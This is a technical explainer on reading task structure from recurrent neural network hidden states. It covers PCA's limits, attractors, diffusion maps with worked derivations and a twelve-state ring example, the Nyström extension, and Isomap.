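# Diffusion maps and other nonlinear methods for reading task structure from recurrent network activity

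## Hidden states, manifolds and task structure

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Within a trial, the hidden state is the network's only record of earlier inputs, so it must encode anything the network keeps track of during a task. After training, the hidden states often lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the network has units. Diffusion maps, Isomap, locally linear embedding and kernel principal component analysis try to recover that surface from a sample of hidden states. Neuroscientists run the same algorithms on recordings of brain activity, and much of the vocabulary comes from neuroscience. Researchers in both fields hope the surface will reveal how the network or brain circuit does its task, but the algorithms don't compute that themselves.

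### From trials to a cloud of points

The simplest recurrent network follows one rule at every step:

h(t+1) = f(W h(t) + U x(t) + b)

Here h(t) is the hidden state at step t, with one entry for each unit, and x(t) is the input. The matrix W holds the connection strengths among the units, U holds those from the input, and b is a constant offset for each unit. The function f, often the hyperbolic tangent, acts on each entry separately and makes the rule nonlinear. A readout, y(t) = g(V h(t)), turns the hidden state into the network's answer. Training adjusts W, U, b and V, which then stay fixed.

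Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, trained a typical variant on twenty short tasks modelled on animal experiments. Their networks have 256 recurrent units, and at each step the hidden state keeps 80 per cent of its old value and takes on 20 per cent of a new one, plus a little noise. Every number in such a network can be inspected, but the main reason to study the hidden states instead is that the recurrent weight matrix W alone has 65,536 entries, too many for anyone to read a strategy from them.

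To do so, a researcher runs the trained network on many trials and saves h at every step. Five hundred trials of a hundred steps give 50,000 points in the state space, which has one axis per unit. The points of one trial, joined in order, form a trajectory. The same approach works for language networks, such as those in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), which sort short requests by what the user wants. Each sentence becomes a sequence of hidden states, and the sequences from a whole test set make up the cloud.

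A manifold is a set of points that looks flat at close range, as the Earth's surface does, whatever its overall shape. The hidden-state manifold is the low-dimensional, usually curved surface near which the visited states lie. The cloud of visited states is only a sample of this surface, often sparse and noisy, as Mitchell-Heggs, Prado and colleagues (2022) stress in *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease*. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the manifold, which is two for the Earth's surface and one for any curve. An embedding assigns a few such coordinates to each hidden state.

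Many papers use "manifold" more loosely than these definitions suggest, for any low-dimensional cloud of points. Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026), in *The geometry of cognition*, reserve the word for geometry that recurs across sessions, animals or splits of the data, has curvature or topology that a linear projection misses, and has been shown to constrain the activity.

A task variable is a quantity that the task requires or allows the network to track. For example, if a network receives an animal's turning speed and must report which way the animal is facing, the heading θ is a task variable. The task structure is that variable together with the rule by which inputs and time change it. Here, the rule adds the turn at each step to θ and starts again from zero after a full circle. A good embedding of this network's hidden states might give each state a position on a ring that matches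 θ, but it would still leave out the rule for updating θ.

### Why principal component analysis overcounts

Most studies begin with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds flat structure. The researcher subtracts the average hidden state from every point and computes the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of units varies together. The eigenvectors of that matrix, called principal components, are perpendicular directions in state space, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance of the points along its eigenvector. Researchers often estimate the dimension by counting the components needed to reach a chosen share of the total variance, commonly between 80 and 99 per cent. An alternative is the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², which equals K when K directions carry equal variance and the rest carry none.

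A circle already causes trouble. The points (cos θ, sin θ) need one coordinate, the angle, but PCA returns two equal eigenvalues because a circle does not fit on a straight line. Now bend the circle through four more directions:

h(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ)

A single angle still determines every entry, and different angles give different points, so the intrinsic dimension is still one. But over all angles, each entry has variance 1/2 and no two entries are correlated, so PCA gives six equal eigenvalues. An 80 per cent variance threshold gives five dimensions, a 90 per cent threshold gives six, and the participation ratio is exactly six. Adding cos 4θ and sin 4θ would raise the participation ratio to eight, and further harmonics would raise it more.

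Curves like this appear whenever units respond to a narrow range of angles. Fadanni and colleagues feed each stimulus direction to their networks through a ring of 32 input units, each with a preferred direction and a bell-shaped response about 22 degrees wide (one standard deviation). For one stimulus of fixed strength, the input varies only with the angle, yet PCA needs six components to pass 90 per cent of the variance, according to eigenvalues calculated from their formula. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021) review a similar case from the brain in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*. The activity of head-direction cells in the mouse thalamus traces out a ring, and position on the ring matches the animal's heading, but the ring twists through many dimensions of state space.

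Jazayeri and Ostojic define a manifold's embedding dimension, or linear dimension, as the number of flat dimensions it occupies. They propose that the intrinsic dimension reflects which variables the activity carries, and that the linear dimension reflects how the circuit processes them. The bent circle partly illustrates why. A readout that takes only weighted sums can produce just a single smooth wave in θ from a flat circle, but from the six-dimensional version it can also produce functions with sharper changes, such as an output that switches near one heading. The extra dimensions in a PCA count can therefore be useful to the network even though they don't represent extra variables.

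PCA can also underestimate dimension. *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* (2020) treats the linear count as an upper limit on the intrinsic dimension, which is right if one keeps enough components to hold the whole surface. It can fail with a variance threshold, because a variable that moves the state only slightly adds little variance and may fall below the cut. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) reports both under- and overestimates for chaotic networks, with results that depend on whether one measures the units before or after the nonlinearity f. The components with the most variance may also not be the most relevant. Bayones and colleagues note that the leading components often track the progress of a trial, which is the same in every condition, while the variables of interest are in smaller components.

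For these reasons, PCA is often the first step. *Statistical physics, Bayesian inference and neural information processing* (2023) recommends using it to find a flat space with enough dimensions to contain the manifold, then using a nonlinear method to look for the curved manifold within it. The nonlinear methods differ mainly in which relations between states they preserve.

### Fixed points, attractors and cycles

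An embedding treats the states as a set of positions, but the update rule also determines where the network goes from each one. Dynamical systems theory has names for the common kinds of behavior that result.

A fixed point is a hidden state that the update leaves unchanged under constant input, so that h* = f(W h* + U x + b). Miller (2016), in *Dynamical systems, attractors, and neural circuits*, compares a stable fixed point to the bottom of a bowl, where a ball rolls back after being pushed. Researchers search by computer for states that the update barely changes, as in *Remapping in a recurrent neural network model of navigation and context inference*. Fixed points depend on the input, so *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* treats each period of constant input within a trial as a separate system with its own fixed points.

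An attractor is a set of states towards which nearby trajectories converge, and the smallest kind is a single stable fixed point. A line attractor is a continuous row of fixed points. A state pushed off the line returns to it, but a state pushed along the line stays at its new position, so position along the line can store a graded quantity such as accumulated evidence. Shifts along the line caused by noise also persist, and Miller points out that the resulting error builds up like a random walk. A ring attractor is a line attractor closed into a loop, which makes it suitable for storing an angle.

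Like a ring attractor, a limit cycle is a closed loop that attracts nearby states, but the state keeps moving around it even under constant input, as in a network that produces a rhythm. A push still has a lasting effect on the position along the cycle, as it does on a line attractor. Scatter plots of states from a ring attractor at many headings and from a limit cycle at many moments can look identical. The two differ in how the points follow one another in time, which a method that discards time order cannot recover.

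### Shape, encoding and operation

Claims about hidden-state geometry tend to conflate three questions: what shape the states form, which variables a state's position on that shape encodes, and what operations the network performs on those variables. For the heading network, the answers would be a ring, the animal's heading, and the addition of each turn to a stored angle.

Answering the first question does not settle the third. Suppose a second network receives a compass reading at every step and copies it to the output. Its states would also form a ring, and position on the ring would match heading, as in the heading network, though it neither integrates nor remembers anything. Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, point out that low-dimensional inputs or behaviour can produce low-dimensional activity in a circuit that has no attractor. Their decisive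 test is whether the same set of states persists over time and across a wide range of conditions, including the removal of the input that specifies the variable. The copying network would fail this test because it would lose its ring without the compass reading.

Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025) prove part of this objection in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*. Suppose that m numbers are enough to specify a trial's entire input. If the network starts every trial from the same state and has no noise, those m numbers and the elapsed time determine the hidden state, so the states occupy at most m + 1 dimensions. The proof covers continuous-time networks with any weights, so the bound applies to random networks as well as trained ones. Pellegrino and Chadwick put m at two for standard working-memory and decision tasks and at one for timing. A three-dimensional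 cloud of states in a decision task is therefore not evidence that the network has learned anything. In navigation, the animal can turn at any moment, so m is infinite. The theorem then sets no finite limit on dimension, and a low-dimensional cloud needs another explanation.

Networks whose states form the same shape and encode the same variable can still perform different operations on it. In *Engineering recurrent neural networks from task-relevant manifolds and dynamics*, Pollock and Jazayeri (2020) solved directly for weights that would make a chosen ring attract nearby states and make the state drift along the ring in a chosen way. The ring represented a colour wheel, and the task was to remember a colour. They built versions with two, four, six and eight fixed points on the ring, and one with a continuum of them. Each network started from 18 evenly spaced positions and ran for 15 seconds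 with noise, 30 times per position. With two fixed points, the memories drifted far towards the nearest stable colour, and the root-mean-square error was 1.12. The error was 0.55 with six fixed points and 0.80 with the continuum, because nothing in the continuum corrected drift along the ring. All five networks have a one-dimensional loop that encodes colour, but the first reduces the colour to a coarse category, while the last can hold any colour but lets it drift. A researcher with enough states from late in the runs might notice them clustering in the first network, but a description that gives only the ring shape and its intrinsic dimension of one would miss this.

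The manifold's geometry may be more informative. Pellegrino and Chadwick also examine distances on the manifold. In a network that must attend to one kind of evidence and ignore another, they find that the manifold shrinks over time in the direction corresponding to the irrelevant evidence, which looks a lot like the operation of ignoring it. However, they derive those distances from the network's equations, and an embedding computed from sampled states may distort them.

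A researcher can often train a decoder, a separate program, to predict a variable from the hidden state. As Jazayeri and Ostojic warn for the brain, successful decoding does not show that anything downstream uses the variable in the same way. In a trained network, the researcher can at least compare the decoder with the readout V.

The third question is the one that matters for understanding a trained network, because we need to know the operation to predict the network's behavior outside the sampled trials. A ring computed from trials with slow turns doesn't show what happens after a very fast turn or a long pause with no input. We can predict both if we know that the network adds turns to a stored angle and how quickly that angle drifts.

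Several kinds of evidence bear on whether the geometry of hidden states reveals how a network works. Mathematical results can establish what an algorithm recovers from enough clean samples. Networks with known task variables can be used to test whether the recovered coordinates match those variables when samples are few and noisy. Exploratory studies can uncover a variable nobody had thought to look for, but they cannot confirm that the network uses it. If a model built from the geometry predicts held-out activity, the geometry captures some of the network's dynamics, or at least a reliable correlate of them.

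A trained network's equations are known, which allows a stricter comparison. Researchers can compute the network's fixed points or fit small models to its motion on an attracting surface. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) takes the second approach and finds that one or two dimensions typically suffice. A stronger test is to set the hidden state to a chosen point on the manifold and check whether the output changes as the supposed variable requires. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) shows why such interventions are needed. Its networks remember a location on a track, PCA shows a loop that maps onto the track, and a fixed-point analysis finds a line attractor that preserves location when the animal stops. The paper still calls these analyses correlative and leaves open whether the low-dimensional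 activity is sufficient to explain the computation.

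## How a diffusion map is computed from hidden states

Straight-line distance in state space is a reliable guide to distance along the hidden-state manifold only when it is very short. Nearly identical states are usually neighbours on the manifold, but where the manifold folds back on itself, two states can be fairly close in a straight line and far apart along the surface. Coifman and Lafon (2006), in *Diffusion maps*, built a method that uses only short distances. It links each saved state to the states near it and defines a random walk along the links. Two states get similar coordinates if walks starting from them tend to end up in the same places.

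The random walker is only a tool for analysing the cloud of hidden states. Its path is not a trajectory of the network, because the walker can step to any nearby state, including one that the network visited earlier or one from a different trial.

### From hidden states to coordinates

Pool the hidden states from all trials and number them h_1 to h_N. The first step scores the similarity of every pair with a Gaussian kernel:

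k(i, j) = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / ε)

The score is 1 for identical states, 0.37 at a distance of √ε and about 0.0001 at three times that distance. The bandwidth is therefore √ε, and pairs of states much further apart than this have little effect.

The second step corrects for uneven sampling. The sum q(i) = Σ_j k(i, j) estimates how densely the saved states crowd around state i, and the correction divides each score by the densities at both ends:

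k_α(i, j) = k(i, j) / (q(i)^α q(j)^α)

The exponent α, usually between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. At α = 0 there is none.

The third step turns the scores into probabilities by dividing each row by its sum, d(i) = Σ_j k_α(i, j). The result, p(i, j) = k_α(i, j) / d(i), is the probability that a walker at state i hops to state j. The factor q(i)^α cancels in this division, so the hop probability is proportional to k(i, j) / q(j)^α. Suppose the network visited one region ten times as often as another. At α = 1, each state in the more visited region gets a tenth of the weight, but there are ten times as many of them, so the extra visits don't make the walker more likely to hop there.

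The fourth step finds the eigenvectors of the matrix P that holds these probabilities:

P ψ_l = λ_l ψ_l

An eigenvector ψ_l of P assigns one number to every hidden state. Multiplying by P replaces each state's number with the average over the walker's possible next positions. If the eigenvalue is near 1, this local averaging barely changes the eigenvector, so the eigenvector varies slowly across the manifold. The first eigenvector, ψ_0, has eigenvalue λ_0 = 1 and the same value at every state, so it can't distinguish between states. If the links connect all the states, every other eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in absolute value.

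Finally, the diffusion map gives state i the coordinates

Ψ_t(i) = (λ_1^t ψ_1(i), λ_2^t ψ_2(i), λ_3^t ψ_3(i), …)

where t is the number of hops. Raising the eigenvalues to the power t shrinks the faster-varying coordinates most. Coifman and Lafon keep only those for which |λ_l|^t exceeds a chosen fraction of |λ_1|^t.

### Why distances in the map are diffusion distances

The diffusion distance between two states measures how much their walkers' destinations differ after t hops:

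D_t(i, j)² = Σ_u [p_t(i, u) − p_t(j, u)]² / π(u)

Here p_t(i, u) is the probability of getting from i to u in t hops, and π(u) = d(u) / Σ_v d(v) is the fraction of time a very long walk spends at u. Dividing by π(u) weights differences at rarely visited states more heavily. The distance is small when many short paths join i and j. Coifman and Lafon expect it to be much more robust to noise than geodesic distance, because it sums over all paths of t hops, while geodesic distance depends on a single shortest path.

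Coifman and Lafon prove that this quantity equals ordinary Euclidean distance between Ψ_t(i) and Ψ_t(j). The proof starts from the matrix A(i, j) = √π(i) p(i, j) / √π(j). The kernel is symmetric, so π(i) p(i, j) = π(j) p(j, i), and A is symmetric too. It therefore has real eigenvalues and perpendicular eigenvectors φ_l of length one. Its eigenvalues are those of P, and the eigenvectors of P are ψ_l(i) = φ_l(i) / √π(i). Writing the t-th power of P in terms of these vectors gives

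p_t(i, u) = Σ_l λ_l^t ψ_l(i) φ_l(u) √π(u)

Now subtract the same expression for j and divide by √π(u). What remains is a sum of the vectors φ_l with coefficients λ_l^t [ψ_l(i) − ψ_l(j)]. Since the φ_l are perpendicular and have length one, squaring and summing over u leaves only the squared coefficients:

D_t(i, j)² = Σ_l λ_l^(2t) [ψ_l(i) − ψ_l(j)]²

The l = 0 term vanishes because ψ_0 is constant, and the remaining terms sum to the squared Euclidean distance in the map. The equality is exact only if the map uses all N − 1 coordinates and each eigenvector is scaled as in the proof, so that Σ_i π(i) ψ_l(i)² = 1. Numerical software often returns eigenvectors of length one, which changes the distances unless the researcher rescales them. The proof also assumes that, over the long run, the walk crosses each link equally often in both directions, which is false for one-way transitions.

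### A ring of twelve states

Consider twelve hidden states evenly spaced around a ring, like a coarse version of the network that tracks an animal's heading. At each step the walker stays where it is with probability 1/2 and moves to each neighbour with probability 1/4. Let θ be the angle of a state, a multiple of 30 degrees. Averaging the wave cos kθ over the walker's next positions gives

½ cos kθ + ¼ cos k(θ + 30°) + ¼ cos k(θ − 30°) = [½ + ½ cos(2πk/12)] cos kθ

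so cos kθ is an eigenvector, and the bracket is its eigenvalue. The same holds for sin kθ. For k = 1, 2 and 3 the eigenvalues are 0.933, 0.75 and 0.5, each belonging to one cosine and one sine.

After one step, the waves with k = 2 and k = 3 still contribute a lot to the map. After ten steps, the factors for k = 1, 2 and 3 are about 0.50, 0.056 and 0.001. The map is then very nearly the flat circle (cos θ, sin θ), up to an overall scale, and one trip around the ring corresponds to one trip around the circle.

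The ring is small enough to check the equality of distances by hand. After one step, walkers from two opposite states cannot have reached any state in common, and π(u) = 1/12 everywhere, so

D_1² = 12 × 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/16) = 9

Opposite states have identical map coordinates for every even k, so those waves add nothing to the squared distance between them. The waves with k = 1, 3 and 5 contribute 6.96, 2.00 and 0.04, which also add up to 9.

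After ten steps, opposite states are 1.41 apart and adjacent ones 0.37, a ratio of 3.8. The ratio in steps around the ring is 6, since a walker needs six steps to reach the opposite state and one to reach a neighbour. The map preserves the order of the states around the ring, but its distances are measured along straight chords across the circle rather than along the arc.

Diffusion maps also recover the circle bent through six dimensions, for which PCA gave six equal eigenvalues. If the angles are evenly spaced, the distance between two states on that curve depends only on the difference between their angles, so the waves cos kθ and sin kθ are again the eigenvectors. With a narrow bandwidth, the pair with k = 1 has the largest eigenvalue below 1. The first two coordinates therefore form an ordinary circle on which θ gives the position, and the later coordinates add no new variable.

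### What the map converges to

On a less regular manifold the eigenvectors have no such simple formula, but mathematicians have worked out what they approach as the number of hidden states N grows and the bandwidth shrinks. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) stresses that the bandwidth has to depend on N, because if it shrinks too fast each state runs out of neighbours. At a suitable rate, (P − I)/ε, where I is the identity matrix, acts on smooth functions more and more like a differential operator. Wormell and Reich (2020), in *Spectral convergence of diffusion maps*, write the operator as follows, up to a constant factor that depends on the form of the kernel:

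L_α f = ½ Δf + (1 − α) ∇log ρ · ∇f

Here ρ is the density of the saved states on the manifold, and Δ is the Laplace–Beltrami operator, which extends the second derivative to curved surfaces. Δ measures how much a function's average over a small patch differs from its value at the centre. The other term is a drift that moves the walker towards densely sampled regions.

At α = 1 the drift vanishes, and the eigenvectors depend only on distances within the manifold, regardless of how often the network visited each part. On any closed curve, the eigenfunctions of Δ are sines and cosines of the length along the curve, so the map turns the curve into a circle. Coifman and Lafon tested this on three closed curves, using unevenly spaced points in no particular order. At α = 1 each curve became a circle with the points at the correct distances along it. With the drift at full strength (α = 0), the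 embeddings had corners where the points were dense.

At α = 1/2 the walk approximates a Langevin diffusion, the motion of a particle that drifts downhill in the potential −log ρ while random noise perturbs it. This setting suits data from such a process because the leading eigenvectors then describe its slowest changes, as *Diffusion maps, spectral clustering and reaction coordinates of dynamical systems* shows with several examples. A trained recurrent network may not behave this way. For example, its state may follow a limit cycle in one direction, whereas a Langevin particle in equilibrium is equally likely to go around a loop in either direction.

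A narrower bandwidth requires more hidden states, and the number required grows quickly with the manifold's dimension d. Coifman and Lafon give the sampling error in the operator as roughly N^(−1/2) ε^(−d/4 − 1/2), where N is the number of hidden states and √ε is the bandwidth. Halving the bandwidth without increasing this error requires 2^(d+2) times as many hidden states, which is 8 times as many for a ring, 16 for a surface and 4,096 for a ten-dimensional manifold.

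That estimate covers the operator's effect on one smooth function, but the map needs the operator's eigenvectors. Wormell and Reich prove that the errors in the eigenvalues and eigenvectors shrink at least as fast as about N^(−2/(8+d)) if the bandwidth is well chosen. Halving this bound takes about 23 times as many samples in one dimension and 32 times as many in two, though the errors shrink faster in practice. The proof assumes independent samples from a flat torus, a box whose opposite faces join, but Wormell and Reich expect the rates to hold on curved manifolds too. They also analyse another normalisation, which uses Sinkhorn weights to make both the rows and the columns of P sum to one. It approximates the same operator as α = 1/2, with a bandwidth error of order ε² instead of ε.

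Hidden states along a trajectory are not independent samples, since each one depends on the last. *Data-Driven Dynamic Factor Modeling via Manifold Learning* (2025) proves convergence for points along a single trajectory of a Langevin diffusion. The proof relies on ergodicity, which means that one long trajectory eventually samples every region in the right proportion. A network that settles at a fixed point and stays there is not ergodic in this sense, so a researcher has to run many trials with different inputs rather than a single long trial.

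Even perfect convergence does not guarantee that the first few coordinates describe the whole manifold. *Distributional Convergence of the Empirical Laplacians with Integral Kernels on Domains* (2025) cites a proof by Jones, Maggioni and Schul that guarantees good coordinates only locally, meaning that the diffusion map stretches or shrinks distances near any chosen point by no more than a bounded factor.

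### Choosing the bandwidth and the number of steps

If the bandwidth is far smaller than the gaps between states, each state links only to itself, P is close to the identity matrix, and all the eigenvalues are near 1. If the bandwidth is far larger than the whole cloud of states, the walker moves to any state with equal probability, and every eigenvalue except the first is near 0. Neither extreme reveals any geometry. Between them, the shape of the kernel stops mattering as the amount of data goes to infinity, but *Diffusion maps, spectral clustering and reaction coordinates of dynamical systems* states that both the kernel's shape and the bandwidth can be crucial for a finite sample.

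Dsilva, Talmon and colleagues (2015), in *Parsimonious Representation of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems Through Manifold Learning*, often set the bandwidth to the median distance between pairs of points. This bandwidth is wide. For states spread evenly around a circle, it equals √2 times the radius, and two opposite states still have a similarity of 0.14. The circle's symmetry fixes the eigenvectors whatever the bandwidth, so the wide kernel does no harm there. On a folded manifold, however, it links sheets that lie far apart along the surface. The bandwidth should be smaller than the gap between the sheets but, by Coifman and Lafon's criterion, larger than the typical displacement caused by noise. If noise is as large as the gap, no bandwidth meets both conditions. Bandwidth values are not directly comparable between papers, because some authors divide the squared distance by ε and others by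 2ε or ε².

The kernel depends on the hidden states only through the distances between them, so the choice of distance matters as well. Dsilva and colleagues simulated 1,000 cells moving along a line and described each moment by a histogram of the cells' positions. The histograms depended on two variables, the share of cells that started out moving right and the time elapsed. Every correlation between the map's coordinates and these variables was below 60 per cent with Euclidean distance between histograms, but above 80 per cent with a distance that measures how far the cells would have to move to turn one histogram into the other. Euclidean distance between hidden states depends most on the units whose activity varies most, which, as with PCA, need not be the most relevant to the task.

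The map becomes coarser as the number of steps t increases. Coifman and Lafon illustrate this with 900 points in three clusters. After 8 steps, the walkers were still in the clusters where they started. After 64 steps, the two closest clusters had merged, and after 1,024 steps, a walker's position did not depend on where it had started. A narrower bandwidth makes each step shorter, so if the bandwidth is halved, a walker needs about four times as many steps to spread equally far.

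Changing t rescales the coordinates but does not change the eigenvectors. Dsilva and colleagues set t = 0, which plots the eigenvectors unscaled. This is convenient when looking for a variable with a small effect on the hidden state, but it also gives unimportant coordinates the same scale as important ones. *Spectral Connectivity Analysis* (2008) notes that the bandwidth and the number of coordinates to keep often interact in a complicated way, so tuning one at a time can mislead. It is sensible to repeat the analysis over a range of bandwidths and trust only the features that persist.

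### Trajectories that linger, and neighbours in time

A trained network's hidden states are spread unevenly because the network moves quickly through some regions and stays longer in others. Fadanni and colleagues describe a network trained to respond immediately in the direction of a stimulus. Before the stimulus, all the units are silent. Afterwards, the state moves out to a ring of attractor states, one position for each direction, and the trajectories together trace a cone. In a network like this, saved states crowd at the tip and on the ring, with relatively few in between. Fadanni and colleagues suspect that uneven density caused one standard estimator to overestimate the cone's intrinsic dimension as 3.34, although two coordinates describe it.

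The natural choice for recovering the shape of such a manifold is α = 1, because the experimenter partly determines how long the network spends in each region. Doubling a waiting period in each trial doubles the number of states saved there, which would change the map without the correction. But the correction only reweights the saved states. If almost none lie between the tip and the ring, the walker rarely crosses from one to the other, and the leading coordinate separates the two groups at any α. Wormell and Reich's proof accordingly assumes that the density never falls to zero. Running more trials, or saving states more often during fast movement, would fill the gap.

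The crowding of hidden states can also be informative, since a region where the network slows down may contain a fixed point. Comparing the maps at α = 0 and α = 1 shows how much of their structure depends on the crowding.

Consecutive states cause a different problem. Suppose the hidden state moves 0.1 units at each step, neighbouring trials run 1 unit apart, and the bandwidth is 0.3. Each state then has six others from its own trial within one bandwidth, while its similarity to the nearest state of another trial is about 0.00001, so the walker almost never leaves its trajectory. The map's leading coordinates would then mostly reflect which trial a state came from, even if the states of all the trials lie on one smooth surface.

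Saving only every tenth state lets the researcher widen the bandwidth without each state's own trial dominating its neighbourhood, although the trials remain just as far apart. The researcher can also set the similarity to zero for pairs from the same trial that are only a few steps apart, which keeps the kernel symmetric. Running more trials is the most direct remedy. The researcher can check for the problem by adding up the probabilities of hops to a different trial.

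Fadanni and colleagues estimated the dimension of the cone with a method that uses only each state's two nearest neighbours. The estimate fell from 7.03 on the full data to 2.05 after thinning. They attribute the difference to small-scale noise, which dominates the shortest distances, rather than to consecutive states.

*Dynamics-Adapted Cone Kernels* (2014) presents kernels for trajectory data that make the random walk spread mainly along the direction of motion, so that the diffusion map follows the flow.

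### Eigenvectors that repeat an earlier coordinate

It is tempting to treat the first two eigenvectors as the two most important variables, as one might with principal components. Dsilva and colleagues show why this fails using a flat strip of length L_1 and width L_2. With evenly spread points and unlimited data, the eigenfunctions are

cos(k_1 π z_1 / L_1) cos(k_2 π z_2 / L_2)

where z_1 and z_2 are the positions along and across the strip. They appear in order of increasing (k_1/L_1)² + (k_2/L_2)². The first, cos(π z_1/L_1), gives the position along the strip. If the strip is more than twice as long as it is wide, the next is cos(2π z_1/L_1), which describes the same position at twice the frequency. On a strip eight times as long as it is wide, the first seven eigenvectors all describe length, and width has to wait. More data would not help, because the repeats are a property of the manifold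 itself.

When the first two diffusion coordinates are cos x and cos 2x, a plot of the second against the first is a parabola, since cos 2x = 2 cos² x − 1. The states have only one degree of freedom, even though the curve looks like a two-dimensional pattern. A line attractor that stores accumulated evidence would show the same effect.

For a network that stores two angles, the manifold may be a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Dsilva and colleagues tested three tori, each a tube of radius 1 bent into a ring of radius 3, 5 or 10. The first two coordinates always gave the angle around the ring. The angle around the tube appeared in coordinates 7 and 8 for the ring of radius 3, 11 and 12 for radius 5, and 15 and 16 for radius 10. A researcher who plotted only the first three coordinates would have missed the second angle in every case.

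Dsilva and colleagues detect repeats by trying to predict each eigenvector from the earlier ones. For each state they fit a linear function to the states with similar earlier coordinates, leaving out the state itself, and use it to predict the next coordinate. They then compute

r_k = √( Σ_i [ψ_k(i) − prediction(i)]² / Σ_i ψ_k(i)² )

A test value near 0 means that the eigenvector ψ_k repeats information from earlier eigenvectors, and a large value suggests that it captures a new direction. On 1,500 points from a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled into a spiral, the test selected eigenvectors 1 and 2 for a roll of height 40, and 1 and 5 for a roll of height 20. In both cases, the selected pair matched the position along the spiral and the height. *Enabling Probabilistic Learning on Manifolds through Double Diffusion Maps* (2025) uses the same test.

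Dropping the repeated coordinates changes diffusion distances by at most a bounded factor if the dropped coordinates are smooth functions of the kept ones. However, eigenvectors that mostly reflect sampling noise are also hard to predict, so a large r_k far down the list is weak evidence of a new variable.

The number of eigenvectors that pass can also exceed the intrinsic dimension. On a ring, cos θ and sin θ both pass because neither determines the other, so the count is two rather than one, as it is with PCA.

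### Placing new states in an existing map

The kernel matrix for N hidden states has N² entries. For 50,000 states, that is 2.5 billion entries, or 20 gigabytes at double precision, so researchers may prefer to compute the map from a subset and add the other states afterwards. They also need to add states when they test the map on new trials or follow the network after a disturbance.

The Nyström extension does this without computing new eigenvectors. For a new hidden state h, it computes the similarity to each of the original states, applies the same density correction and divides by the total to get hop probabilities p(h, j). The new coordinate is then

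ψ_l(h) = (1/λ_l) Σ_j p(h, j) ψ_l(j)

If h is one of the original states, this is the eigenvector equation, so the formula returns the state's existing coordinate. Dividing by λ_l magnifies errors in coordinates with small eigenvalues. On the twelve-state ring, it multiplies errors by 1.07 for k = 1 and by about 15 for k = 5.

The formula also returns coordinates for a state far from the manifold, because dividing its similarities by their total gives probabilities that sum to one, even if every similarity is tiny. A researcher should therefore check the unnormalised total similarity before using the coordinates of a disturbed state. If the total is close to zero, the map has no data near that state.

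Kemeth, Bertalan and colleagues (2021) put the extension to practical use in *Initializing LSTM Internal States via Manifold Learning*. They trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores, to predict one of the two concentrations in a simulated chemical oscillator. The network's internal state consists of two vectors of four numbers each. Starting from zero, both vectors settled within a few steps onto two-dimensional manifolds, consistent with the oscillator's two variables. But the network could end up at the wrong phase of the oscillation if it received too few true measurements before it began to predict.

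To avoid this, Kemeth and colleagues computed a diffusion map of short windows of measurements, not of the hidden states. They set α = 0 and report that other values gave qualitatively similar maps. They then used a second kernel method to learn a function from positions in the map to hidden states, using only states from after the network had settled. The Nyström extension placed five new measurements in the map, and the learned function gave a starting state for the network. In the example they show, predictions from this state followed the oscillator closely. When the same network started from zero and read the same five measurements, it settled into the wrong phase.

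## What Isomap, locally linear embedding and kernel PCA preserve

Diffusion maps preserve diffusion distance, whereas Isomap aims to preserve geodesic distances, the lengths of the shortest paths along the hidden-state manifold. Locally linear embedding (LLE) preserves each hidden state's position relative to its nearest neighbours. Kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA) runs ordinary PCA after a nonlinear change of coordinates, so it preserves the directions of greatest variance in those coordinates. The methods may all produce similar pictures from clean, evenly spread samples, but they fail in different ways on the crowded, uneven samples that a trained network produces.

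### Isomap lays shortest paths out flat

Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford (2000) introduced Isomap in *A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*. Isomap first links each state to its neighbours, either the K nearest states or all those within a chosen radius, and records the straight-line length of each link. It then finds the shortest route through the links between every pair of states. The length of this route, d_G(i, j), estimates the geodesic distance between the two states. Finally, classical multidimensional scaling turns these lengths into coordinates.

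Scaling starts from the matrix S of squared path lengths and computes

B = −½ H S H, with H = I − (1/N) 1 1ᵀ

Here 1 is a column of ones, and multiplying by H on both sides subtracts the mean from every row and column. If the distances come from points in flat space, B(i, j) is the inner product of the positions of i and j, measured from the centre of all the points. Isomap takes the eigenvectors v_l of B with the largest eigenvalues λ_l and gives state i the coordinates

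y(i) = (√λ_1 v_1(i), √λ_2 v_2(i), …)

No other choice of the same number of coordinates brings the inner products closer to B in total squared error.

With enough clean samples, Isomap provably recovers the geometry of any manifold that unrolls into a convex region of flat space. This includes a line attractor and a curved sheet that unrolls into a rectangle, but not a ring, torus or sphere. For the proof to guarantee that path lengths come out at most 1 per cent too short, each link between neighbouring samples must be shorter than about 0.31 times the manifold's tightest radius of curvature and shorter than the smallest gap between separate folds.

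Tenenbaum and colleagues tested Isomap on 698 computer-generated images of a face, each with 4,096 pixels. The images differed only in two pose angles and the direction of the light. Isomap's three coordinates correlated with these variables at 0.99, 0.90 and 0.92.

### A ring does not fit its own distances

The twelve-state ring shows what happens outside the guarantee. If each step has length 1, two states m places apart are d(m) = min(m, 12 − m) apart along the ring. The ring's symmetry again makes the waves cos kθ and sin kθ eigenvectors of B, with eigenvalues

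λ_k = −½ Σ_m d(m)² cos(2πkm/12), summed over m = 0, …, 11

The eigenvalues for k = 1 to 5 come in pairs, at 44.8, −12, 6, −4 and 3.2, and k = 6 gives a single eigenvalue of −3. If the distances came from points in flat space, none of the eigenvalues could be negative, because each coordinate is scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue and −12 has no real square root.

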